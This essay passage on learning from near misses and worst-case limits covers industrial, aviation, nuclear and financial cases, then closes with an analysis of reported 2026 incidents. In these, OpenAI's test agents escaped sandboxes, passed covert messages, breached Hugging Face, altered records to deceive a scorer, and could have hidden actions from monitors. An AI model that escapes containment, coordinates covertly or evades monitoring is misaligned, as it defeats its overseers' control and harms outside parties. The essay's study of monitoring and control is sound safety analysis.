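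A second set of experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants made decisions about operating a Mars rover whose wheels might fail. In one experiment, everyone received the same failure data, but only one group saw a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley attributed this to the situation feeling less dangerous, which is different from its calculated risk.

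Surviving a danger is evidence of safety, so perhaps these people were learning correctly, but it should reassure people much less if they already have good failure data. Suppose that 40 of 100 earlier rovers broke a wheel in a storm, and three more then get through undamaged. The estimated chance of failure falls only from 40 to about 39 per cent. Someone with no earlier data, who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, would lower the estimate from 50 to 20 per cent.

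A near miss can also reveal a danger that an ordinary success does not. Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards, and its engineers believe that each fails once in every 100 times it is needed, so that both fail together once in 10,000. One day the first safeguard fails, but the second prevents an accident. If the investigation finds that the first really fails once in ten times, the estimated chance of both failing rises to one in 1,000, ten times what the engineers had believed.

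How people interpret a near miss seems to affect how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied people facing dangers such as a hurricane or a storm near an oil rig. People took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not happened, and more precautions when they saw it as one that had almost happened. A homeowner is therefore probably more likely to buy insurance after a tree falls a metre from the house than after a storm turns away at sea.

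These experiments used invented situations in which a wrong answer had little consequence, but some evidence from real decisions is consistent with their results. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from Kunreuther and colleagues (1978) suggesting that people who were lucky enough to escape flood damage later let their flood insurance lapse, though some may have grown tired of paying for it. Still, precursor analysis has an advantage over an informal review because it requires the analyst to write down how the event could have ended.

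### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

Many companies assume that they can prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who claimed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers draw these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If all the accidents have the same causes, a company that reduces the minor ones should also reduce the major ones.

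BP's Texas City refinery is a strong counterexample. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed. Its vapour exploded and killed 15 people. The refinery's injury rates had looked good before the explosion. BP commissioned an independent panel, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the danger of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

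Everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. Gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent most everyday injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing, which can cause an explosion. Suppose a refinery has 300 hand injuries and ten overfilled towers a year. If it halves the hand injuries, its total incidents fall from 310 to 160 and its managers may collect a bonus, but the chance of an explosion stays the same.

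Small events can still be useful warnings. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board found that operators at Texas City had overfilled the same tower during earlier start-ups. Unlike a cut hand, those overfills were precursors of the explosion. Heinrich's claim is reasonable when minor and major accidents share a mechanism, and managers have to establish that they do before relying on the count of minor accidents.

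Aviation and nuclear power give further reasons to distrust a simple count of incidents. Between 2024 and 2025 the airline accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights. ITTN reports that the fatality risk, which also reflects the share of people on board who die, rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights over the same period. Two crashes caused more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors in the American nuclear figures accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the number of precursors by nearly half but the risk by less than a fifth.

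### The 737 MAX

The aviation system can also identify the right danger but act too late. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, as FlightGlobal reported.

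According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft, the analysis predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, even with the emergency directive in force. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the fleet only after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

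The estimate of fifteen crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. If all the aircraft flew for the full 30 years and the risk was spread evenly, that is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, and about 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until then would have a little over a 2 per cent chance of a crash. On those figures, waiting until July rather than grounding the aircraft at once may have seemed tolerable.

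The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. The committee thought this far too optimistic. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react and described the result as "catastrophic". If ten pilots in 100 responded wrongly, the same model would predict about 150 crashes over the life of the fleet, and roughly a 20 per cent chance of a crash before July.

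The second crash came just over three months after the analysis. By the FAA's own figures, the chance of a crash that soon was about 1 per cent. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low. A conservative assumption about the pilots would have made the case for grounding much stronger, without requiring anyone to imagine a new kind of failure.

FAA officials defended the decision. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was sufficient, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, told Congress that the FAA hadn't known the root cause at the time. He later acknowledged in writing that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, officials had told two senior members of the committee that the first crash was a "one-off".

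AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* says that a later government review found the FAA's guidance on risk after an accident was a decade old and that the agency lacked measurable data on how pilots behave. The review also found that the FAA waited for better data after the second crash and did not overrule its own staff. According to HSToday, the inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet. Without a rule agreed in advance, officials could see an alarming estimate and still decide to wait.

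### Conditions for success

Learning from incidents requires many similar operations. With 38.7 million flights a year, a fault that causes an accident once in a million flights causes about 39 a year, which investigators can compare. In an industry with 10,000 operations a year, the same fault would cause one accident a century. The NRC partly makes up for having few reactors to study by extracting more information from each event, but it then has to rely on its models.

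Learning from incidents also works only if whoever is supposed to learn survives the losses. Of the 51 airline accidents in 2025, 43 killed nobody. Even after the worst crash, investigators, manufacturers and thousands of other aircraft remain, so the industry can apply the lesson. The industry's ability to recover doesn't justify waiting for a crash when engineers already know about a defect.

Learning from one accident helps prevent the next only if the same mechanism is still at work. Metal fatigue cracks a wing in much the same way from year to year, and aircraft of one type may fly for decades, so a repair stays useful for a long time. The ways components fail in American reactors have also been stable, and Hunter reports no new ones in the decade to 2024.

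Learning from incidents requires people to report honestly, even when a report will cost them money. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots couldn't switch freely between the 737 MAX and the previous model. The House Transportation Committee found a 2013 Boeing email warning that presenting the flight-control software MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing later gave MCAS much more power over the aircraft, and the FAA staff who assessed pilot training didn't learn of the change until after the first crash.

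Finally, fixes have to arrive faster than the system changes. Boeing delivered nearly 150 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes, which increased the fleet by about 60 per cent while the software was still defective. If a fleet doubles steadily over the time a repair takes, there are about 44 per cent more flights on defective aircraft than if it had stayed the same size. If it doubles three times, there are more than three times as many. If the manufacturer replaces the design before the repair is ready, as an AI developer may do with a model, engineers may finish fixing a version that hardly anyone still uses.

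## Why have worst-case limits failed in engineering and finance?

On the Japanese island of Okushiri, engineers built a sea wall 4.5 metres high after a tsunami in 1983. Ten years later an 11-metre flood went over it in places, and Japan built a new wall 11 metres high, as Synolakis and Kânoğlu recount in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015). Both times, the builders based their worst-case limit on the flood that had just happened, so planning for the worst case can turn out to be planning for the last incident. Experts have also set limits by judgement and by calculation, and those have failed in other ways.

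### Fukushima and Onagawa

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also based its first tsunami limit for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on a past event. In 1960 an earthquake off Chile sent a tsunami across the Pacific that reached 3.122 metres near the site. TEPCO used that height in its permit applications, although the last two decimal places had no meaning for a wave of that size. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), estimating tsunami heights from past tsunamis was common practice at the time.

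TEPCO revised the estimate several times. The heights below are all above the same reference level at a nearby port.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Wave height | Flood level on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Tsunami of 1960 from Chile | 3.1 m | – |
| 2002 | Simulated earthquakes, based on the historical record | 5.7 m | – |
| 2008 | Trial: large earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2 m | 13.7–15.7 m |
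| 2008 | Trial: model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 m | – |
| 2009 | Method of 2002 with new sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m | – |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | about 13 m | 15.5 m |

The highest figure from the 2008 trial, 15.7 metres, is a flood level on land, so it is comparable to the 15.5-metre flood level of 2011, not the 13-metre wave. The trial underestimated the wave by about 3 metres, but its flood level was within 0.2 metres of the actual one.

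The method of 2002 came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Its users started from past earthquakes, whereas Dutch dike-builders start from a chosen yearly chance of flooding. They simulated each earthquake many times, varying the fault slightly, to look for waves higher than any on record. This was better than planning only for the highest recorded wave, but the method divided the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and based each segment's maximum earthquake on that segment's history. TEPCO knew of no great earthquake off Fukushima, so it planned for a magnitude of about 7.5. Also in 2002, a government research body concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. An earthquake's moment, the standard measure of its size, grows about 32-fold with each unit of magnitude. The government's earthquake was therefore about 11 times as large as TEPCO's,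 and the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011 was nearly 180 times as large.

The earthquake record that TEPCO relied on was also poor. Older magnitude scales underestimate earthquakes above around magnitude 8, and the seismologist Hiroo Kanamori found that one of them would have put the 2011 earthquake at only 8.2. A catalogue compiled on such a scale would barely distinguish the greatest earthquakes from large ones.

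TEPCO had also altered the plant's site by cutting a coastal bluff from about 30 metres high down to 10. This made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater, and put the buildings closer to bedrock. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a seismologist on the investigation committee who explained that nobody had recorded great tsunami damage there because a high cliff had stood on the spot. The local record therefore described the coast as it was before TEPCO lowered it.

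TEPCO told the National Research Council's committee that it had not acted on the 2008 trials because it had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers' society nor government agencies believed that large tsunamis could originate there, and nobody had yet established the source of the tsunami of 869. A spokesman gave a similar defense in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, saying the trial assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO asked the society to review its method, and expected the new version in 2013.

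Whether it was reasonable to wait depended partly on how likely a very large tsunami was in the meantime. Research published in 2001 had suggested that one might strike that coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If the chance is one in 1,000 each year, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4 per cent chance of being hit, but the chance during a five-year study is only about 0.5 per cent. However, by the time of the 2008 trials, 1,139 years had passed since the tsunami of 869, which is longer than even the longest suggested interval. If such tsunamis come at all regularly, the chance was by then well above one in 1,000 a year.

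The National Research Council lists measures TEPCO could have taken that were cheaper than a huge new sea wall, such as sealing doorways, raising the generators and batteries, and putting spare equipment on higher ground. These might not have saved the plant, but they could have given its staff more time. The committee found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had acted on smaller revisions, raising some seawater pumps after its 2009 estimate of 6.1 metres. It did not act on an uncertain estimate of 10 metres.

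On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the basements of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled 12 of its 13 emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. Having 13 generators was good protection against individual breakdowns, but most of them stood where a single flood could reach them.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave of about the same height. In 1968 engineers at its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, interviewed local people, studied the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933, and put the likely maximum at about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's figure. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and built the plant at 14.8 metres even though they didn't know how high either had been at the site. Later studies raised the estimate to 9.1 metres and then 13.6 metres, still below the height of the plant.

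The earthquake cut four of Onagawa's five outside power lines, and seawater got into a basement and stopped two generators, but all three reactors reached a safe shutdown within half a day. Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), in *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, say the important equipment worked soundly. They are Tohoku Electric managers, but an outside team from the International Atomic Energy Agency also found the plant's structures "remarkably undamaged", according to UN News' *Japanese nuclear plant ‘remarkably undamaged’ in earthquake* (2012).

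The engineers at Onagawa forecast the tsunami no better than TEPCO did. They treated the 3 metres as a minimum, which is all a past record can provide, and used their judgement to add almost 12 metres. They were also lucky that the wave did not reach the main site, because the ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake and the wave came within a metre of the site.

A much smaller correction was enough at Tokai Daini, a plant further south. Its operators had raised their estimate of tsunami height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres after modelling an earthquake like one in 1677, and they finished a 6.1-metre wall around the seawater pumps on 9 March 2011. The tsunami arrived two days later and reached 5.4 metres. Two of the three emergency generators kept running.

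### The mortgage stress test

Financial regulators have also based a worst case on past losses, and in one instance Congress required them to. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American home loans, and by June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to check every quarter that both companies had enough capital to survive ten bad years. The law also required OFHEO to base those years on the worst losses on loans made over at least two consecutive years, in neighbouring states that together had at least 5 per cent of the US population.

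OFHEO's search led to loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test assumed that house prices everywhere would follow the path they had taken in that region from 1984 to 1993. This looked harsh because it applied one region's slump to the whole country at once. When the test came into force in 2002, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag estimated that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

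Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force, through June 2008. That September, the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue cost the Treasury $187.5 billion.

To find out what had gone wrong, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt part of the test in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The part they rebuilt covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. The house-price scenario was too mild. It assumed that prices would fall by 11 per cent from their peak, but they fell by almost 18 per cent. It also assumed that prices would rise by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

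A harsher scenario would not have been enough to make OFHEO's model accurate. Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates, and four to five times as many borrowers still defaulted during the crisis as it predicted. For the two years after the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5 per cent of loans would default, but about 2 per cent did.

OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never fitted it again. In the older data, someone who borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed less than 60 per cent. In data up to the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. When Frame and colleagues refitted the model every quarter, its errors after 2006 fell by about half.

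They also calculated when a better test would have given a warning. The law required the companies to hold capital of at least 0.45 per cent of the loans they guaranteed. With OFHEO's model and its assumed prices, estimated losses didn't pass that level until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. Either using the actual fall in prices or refitting the model would have given the warning three quarters earlier. With both changes, and extra data on borrowers' credit scores, paperwork and local unemployment, estimated losses would have passed the minimum by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. But OFHEO couldn't have known in 2006 how prices would fall, so it would have had to assume something equally bad without a precedent.

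Even the improved test had a serious gap, because it covered only loans that the companies already held. More than half of their loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. According to this test, the companies could have survived the same housing crash two years earlier with no capital at all, a result that Frame and colleagues found implausible. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, because any assumption about them would be "inherently speculative". They were right, but leaving those loans out amounted to assuming that they would add no risk. An AI developer that tests only its current models, and then plans safeguards for the next two years, makes the same assumption about its future models.

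The rules may have discouraged OFHEO from updating the test. The agency had to publish the whole model, down to the individual parameters, so any important change would have meant a lot of administrative work. An earlier alarm would also have required the companies to raise a lot of capital quickly or cut back their lending, and less mortgage credit might have made the housing crash worse.

Frame and colleagues think a stress test can be sound even if reality turns out worse than its scenario. Regulators could choose a scenario so extreme that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would never fail, but the extra safety might cost more than it was worth. This is a fair defence of the 11 per cent, but it doesn't justify leaving the model unchanged for six years while the loans changed.

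### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, no large commercial reactor had ever had a serious accident, so American nuclear regulators had no accident record to plan from. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study called WASH-740. It described a meltdown at a large reactor with no containment building, the thick shell that keeps radioactive material in. In this scenario, half the core escaped into the air as fine particles in the worst possible weather. The study estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

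The US Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study WASH-740 estimated the probability of a major accident at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. For a country with 100 reactors, that means between one such accident every 1,000 years and one every 10 million years. Few decisions would be the same at both rates. When the commission's experts revised the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors that companies were then designing, their estimate of the possible death toll rose to 45,000.

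Regulators could hardly use an accident like that as the standard for licensing a plant, and they believed the assumptions behind it were unrealistic. They instead used the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts judged could believably happen. A company had to show that its plant would protect the public if that accident happened.

For water-cooled reactors, the experts chose as the worst case a sudden and complete break in one of the largest pipes carrying coolant to the core. At first they relied on the containment building to keep in whatever escaped. As reactors grew, the commission's advisers realised that a molten core might break through the containment, so the emergency pumps had to stop the core from melting. The large pipe break became the design basis for those pumps.

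Pumps that can replace water pouring out of a reactor's largest pipe can't necessarily replace water leaking from a small one, although it seems that they should. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses within seconds, and pumps that deliver a lot of water at low pressure can refill the reactor automatically. With a small leak, the pressure stays high, so those pumps can't force water in and the plant needs others that can. The leak may also go on for hours, during which the operators have to work out what is happening and can make it worse.

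A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, known as WASH-1400. The team began by listing the ways an accident could start, rather than by choosing the worst accident. They then traced what might fail next in each case and multiplied the probabilities along each path. Analysts later did much the same for the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. The team found that small breaks and routine disturbances, such as the loss of a water pump, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break did.

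Suppose, using invented figures, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That gives one meltdown in a million years. Suppose also that a pump stops three times a year, and its safeguards fail one time in 100,000. That gives 30 meltdowns in a million years. Pump failures would therefore cause 30 times as many meltdowns as pipe breaks, even though the safeguards against them are 1,000 times as reliable.

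In 1978 a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its figures, though the committee thought the method valuable and wanted regulators to use it more. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in one part of the system, feared it was overfilling and cut the flow. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and about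 half the core melted.

No large pipe had broken, and the emergency pumps had worked until the operators reduced the flow. The accident combined a routine disturbance with a small leak, the kind of sequence Rasmussen's team had warned about. In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

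Designing for the maximum credible accident did give the plant some protection. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and the public received very little radiation. Preparing for a severe accident can also limit the damage from lesser ones that nobody listed, but only if the same safeguards work against both. A developer prepared for an AI agent that copies itself to outside servers in a single night might still miss one that changes a few access permissions each week.

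### When the calculation is wrong

Planners can also choose the right event but miscalculate its size. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died from the radiation.

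The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to feed the explosion and had left out the reaction of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Their range of 4 to 8 million tonnes reflected uncertainty only about the reactions they had included. Adding a 50% safety margin to the top of the range would have prepared them for 12 million tonnes, which was still too low.

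Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo to show how an argument about risk can fail even when experts make it and know the stakes are high. The physics was sound, but the designers' model of the bomb was incomplete. In other cases the theory itself is wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The arithmetic can also be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

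A report that gives the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability if its argument is sound. The total has to include the chance that the argument is flawed:

total risk = (risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 100. The first part comes to just under one in a billion. The second is

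1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues use a milder example, where the risk if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, and get about 1 in a million.

The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error, because any step could be wrong. One analysis used about 30 steps to assess whether a particle accelerator in New York could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth,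 and put the risk below two in a billion a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent.

Ord and colleagues say that this field had already produced a mistake. The accelerator had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety argument ignored what others later called the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right to reject the anthropic shadow, Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was the mistake, but either way a careful published argument about the end of the world was flawed.

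A risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall, so a possible flaw in the report matters even though it could just as easily mean that the report overstated the risk. If the report had put the risk at 10 per cent, the same possible flaw would change the total only to 9.99 per cent. The formula therefore matters mainly for catastrophes that experts consider almost impossible.

The risk given a flaw is harder to defend than the other figures, because a report can contain a wrong number and still be right that nothing will happen. If the risk given a flaw in the example were one in a million, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to use, and suggest working backwards from the risk society would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. A disaster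 would have killed 6.5 billion people, so the risk from a flawed argument had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overconfident to assume it was that low without an argument.

Taken too far, this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it helps less when people can describe how a new technology might cause a disaster and can't say how plausible that is, as in most arguments about AI catastrophe.

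The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, and the other figures are as in the first example. If the developer refines the analysis until it gives one in a trillion, the total risk is still about one in 100,000. If a second team instead reaches one in a billion by a separate argument, also with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. This holds only if the two teams' mistakes are independent. Two teams of bomb designers who both believed that lithium-7 would not react would have made the same wrong prediction.

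## Do AI incidents give enough warning of worse ones?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI blocked the route they had used and expanded its monitoring. On 20 September, another of its agents reached the internet by a different route. The two escapes are a fairly good test of last-incident planning, because the same company faced the same kind of failure twice, with two months in between to apply what it had learned.

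### The July breach

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack computer systems: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and a more capable research model for internal use only. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, environments cut off from the internet. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

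Some problems in the test may have had no solution. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they found they could leave each other messages in an internal service for downloading software. They later reached the internet through a flaw in the same service. METR found about 1,200 agents using the service this way between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including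 login details for a security-monitoring tool.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the download service. OpenAI investigated and locked the service down, but ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the company still didn't understand the full scale of the problem.

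The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the alert. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The events of May and June were precursors in the sense used here, because agents had already communicated, moved through the network and reached the internet. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and found out what the agents were doing, it would probably have prevented the breach. The incidents gave enough warning, but the people who saw them did not recognise how serious they were.

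### The repairs and the second escape

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI promised more secure research environments, more research on making models behave as intended, and wider monitoring of their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

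According to Business Today, the expanded monitoring uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the full record to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI applies this to all reinforcement learning and evaluation of its most advanced models. Before July, models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI didn't monitor by default, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

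The agent that escaped in September was training on a search task. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the internet address filter and asked a public chatbot about a research question. Fixing the software flaw from July could not have closed this gap.

In its safety case for the training run, OpenAI assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. Because OpenAI had allowed for an escape, it still had a defence when containment failed.

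This time OpenAI not only closed the gap but also stopped the affected run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents search for ways out of its training environments. After July it had reduced the number of internet connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying its agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services".

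OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without internet access on 1 October. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the halt lasted 11 days.

The repairs made after July had left nearly every remaining connection open to attack, and OpenAI discovered this only when it looked for routes that no agent was known to have used. But the September escape prompted that search. Blocking all internet access during training also means OpenAI depends less on listing every route correctly, although someone still has to make sure the block works.

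In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a layered system that no longer centred on the July route. During training, when nobody can be sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains more access to the outside world, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on other controls. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, but OpenAI itself still decides whether the protections are sufficient.

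### A replay and a real test

OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face.

The result is encouraging, but the people who built the system already knew what had happened in July. A replay shows that the monitoring fits a known event, but not how the agents would have behaved if it had been running. In July the agents altered records of their own actions to deceive the test's automatic scorer, so they might also have tried to deceive a monitor they knew about.

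Replaying one bad incident also doesn't show how often a monitoring system raises false alarms. If a company monitors 50,000 harmless runs a day and its system wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 50 false alarms to examine every day, and a genuine alert may look much like them. OpenAI's staff received a genuine alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

The September escape was a better test because nobody had designed the monitoring around it. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

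The whole response took about two hours and 50 minutes. That would have been soon enough to stop the July agents, which needed more than 30 hours to get from their sandbox into Hugging Face, but not agents working 11 times as fast.

According to IT之家, OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research projects don't need their own shutdown systems. Given the September alert and response times, OpenAI could have ended the run in under 20 minutes if the reviewer had immediately decided to stop it.

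One successful detection tells us little about how reliable the monitoring is. By the 95 per cent standard used earlier for clean records, it rules out only detection rates below 5 per cent. It is also a biased sample, because OpenAI is more likely to know about an escape its monitoring caught than about one it missed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

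### Had the safety frameworks foreseen this?

If planners who start from imagined catastrophes also missed the danger, what happened in July counts against their method too. OpenAI had planned this way for years. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two. A model that reaches the High threshold must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches the Critical threshold must also have them during development.

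Under this rule, a model could be dangerous enough to need safeguards before release but not during an internal test. OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical threshold by July. According to its technical report, its safeguards for released products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. So OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard, but the framework didn't require it during internal testing, when the failure happened.

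OpenAI had anticipated some of the agents' behaviour in its framework. It listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research categories, but these were subjects for further study and lacked the established tests and safeguards it had for biological, chemical and cyber risks. To qualify for those tests and safeguards, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for a company that has to test for it, but it delays action on failures that nobody yet knows how to measure. The company's list also didn't include large numbers of agents working together.

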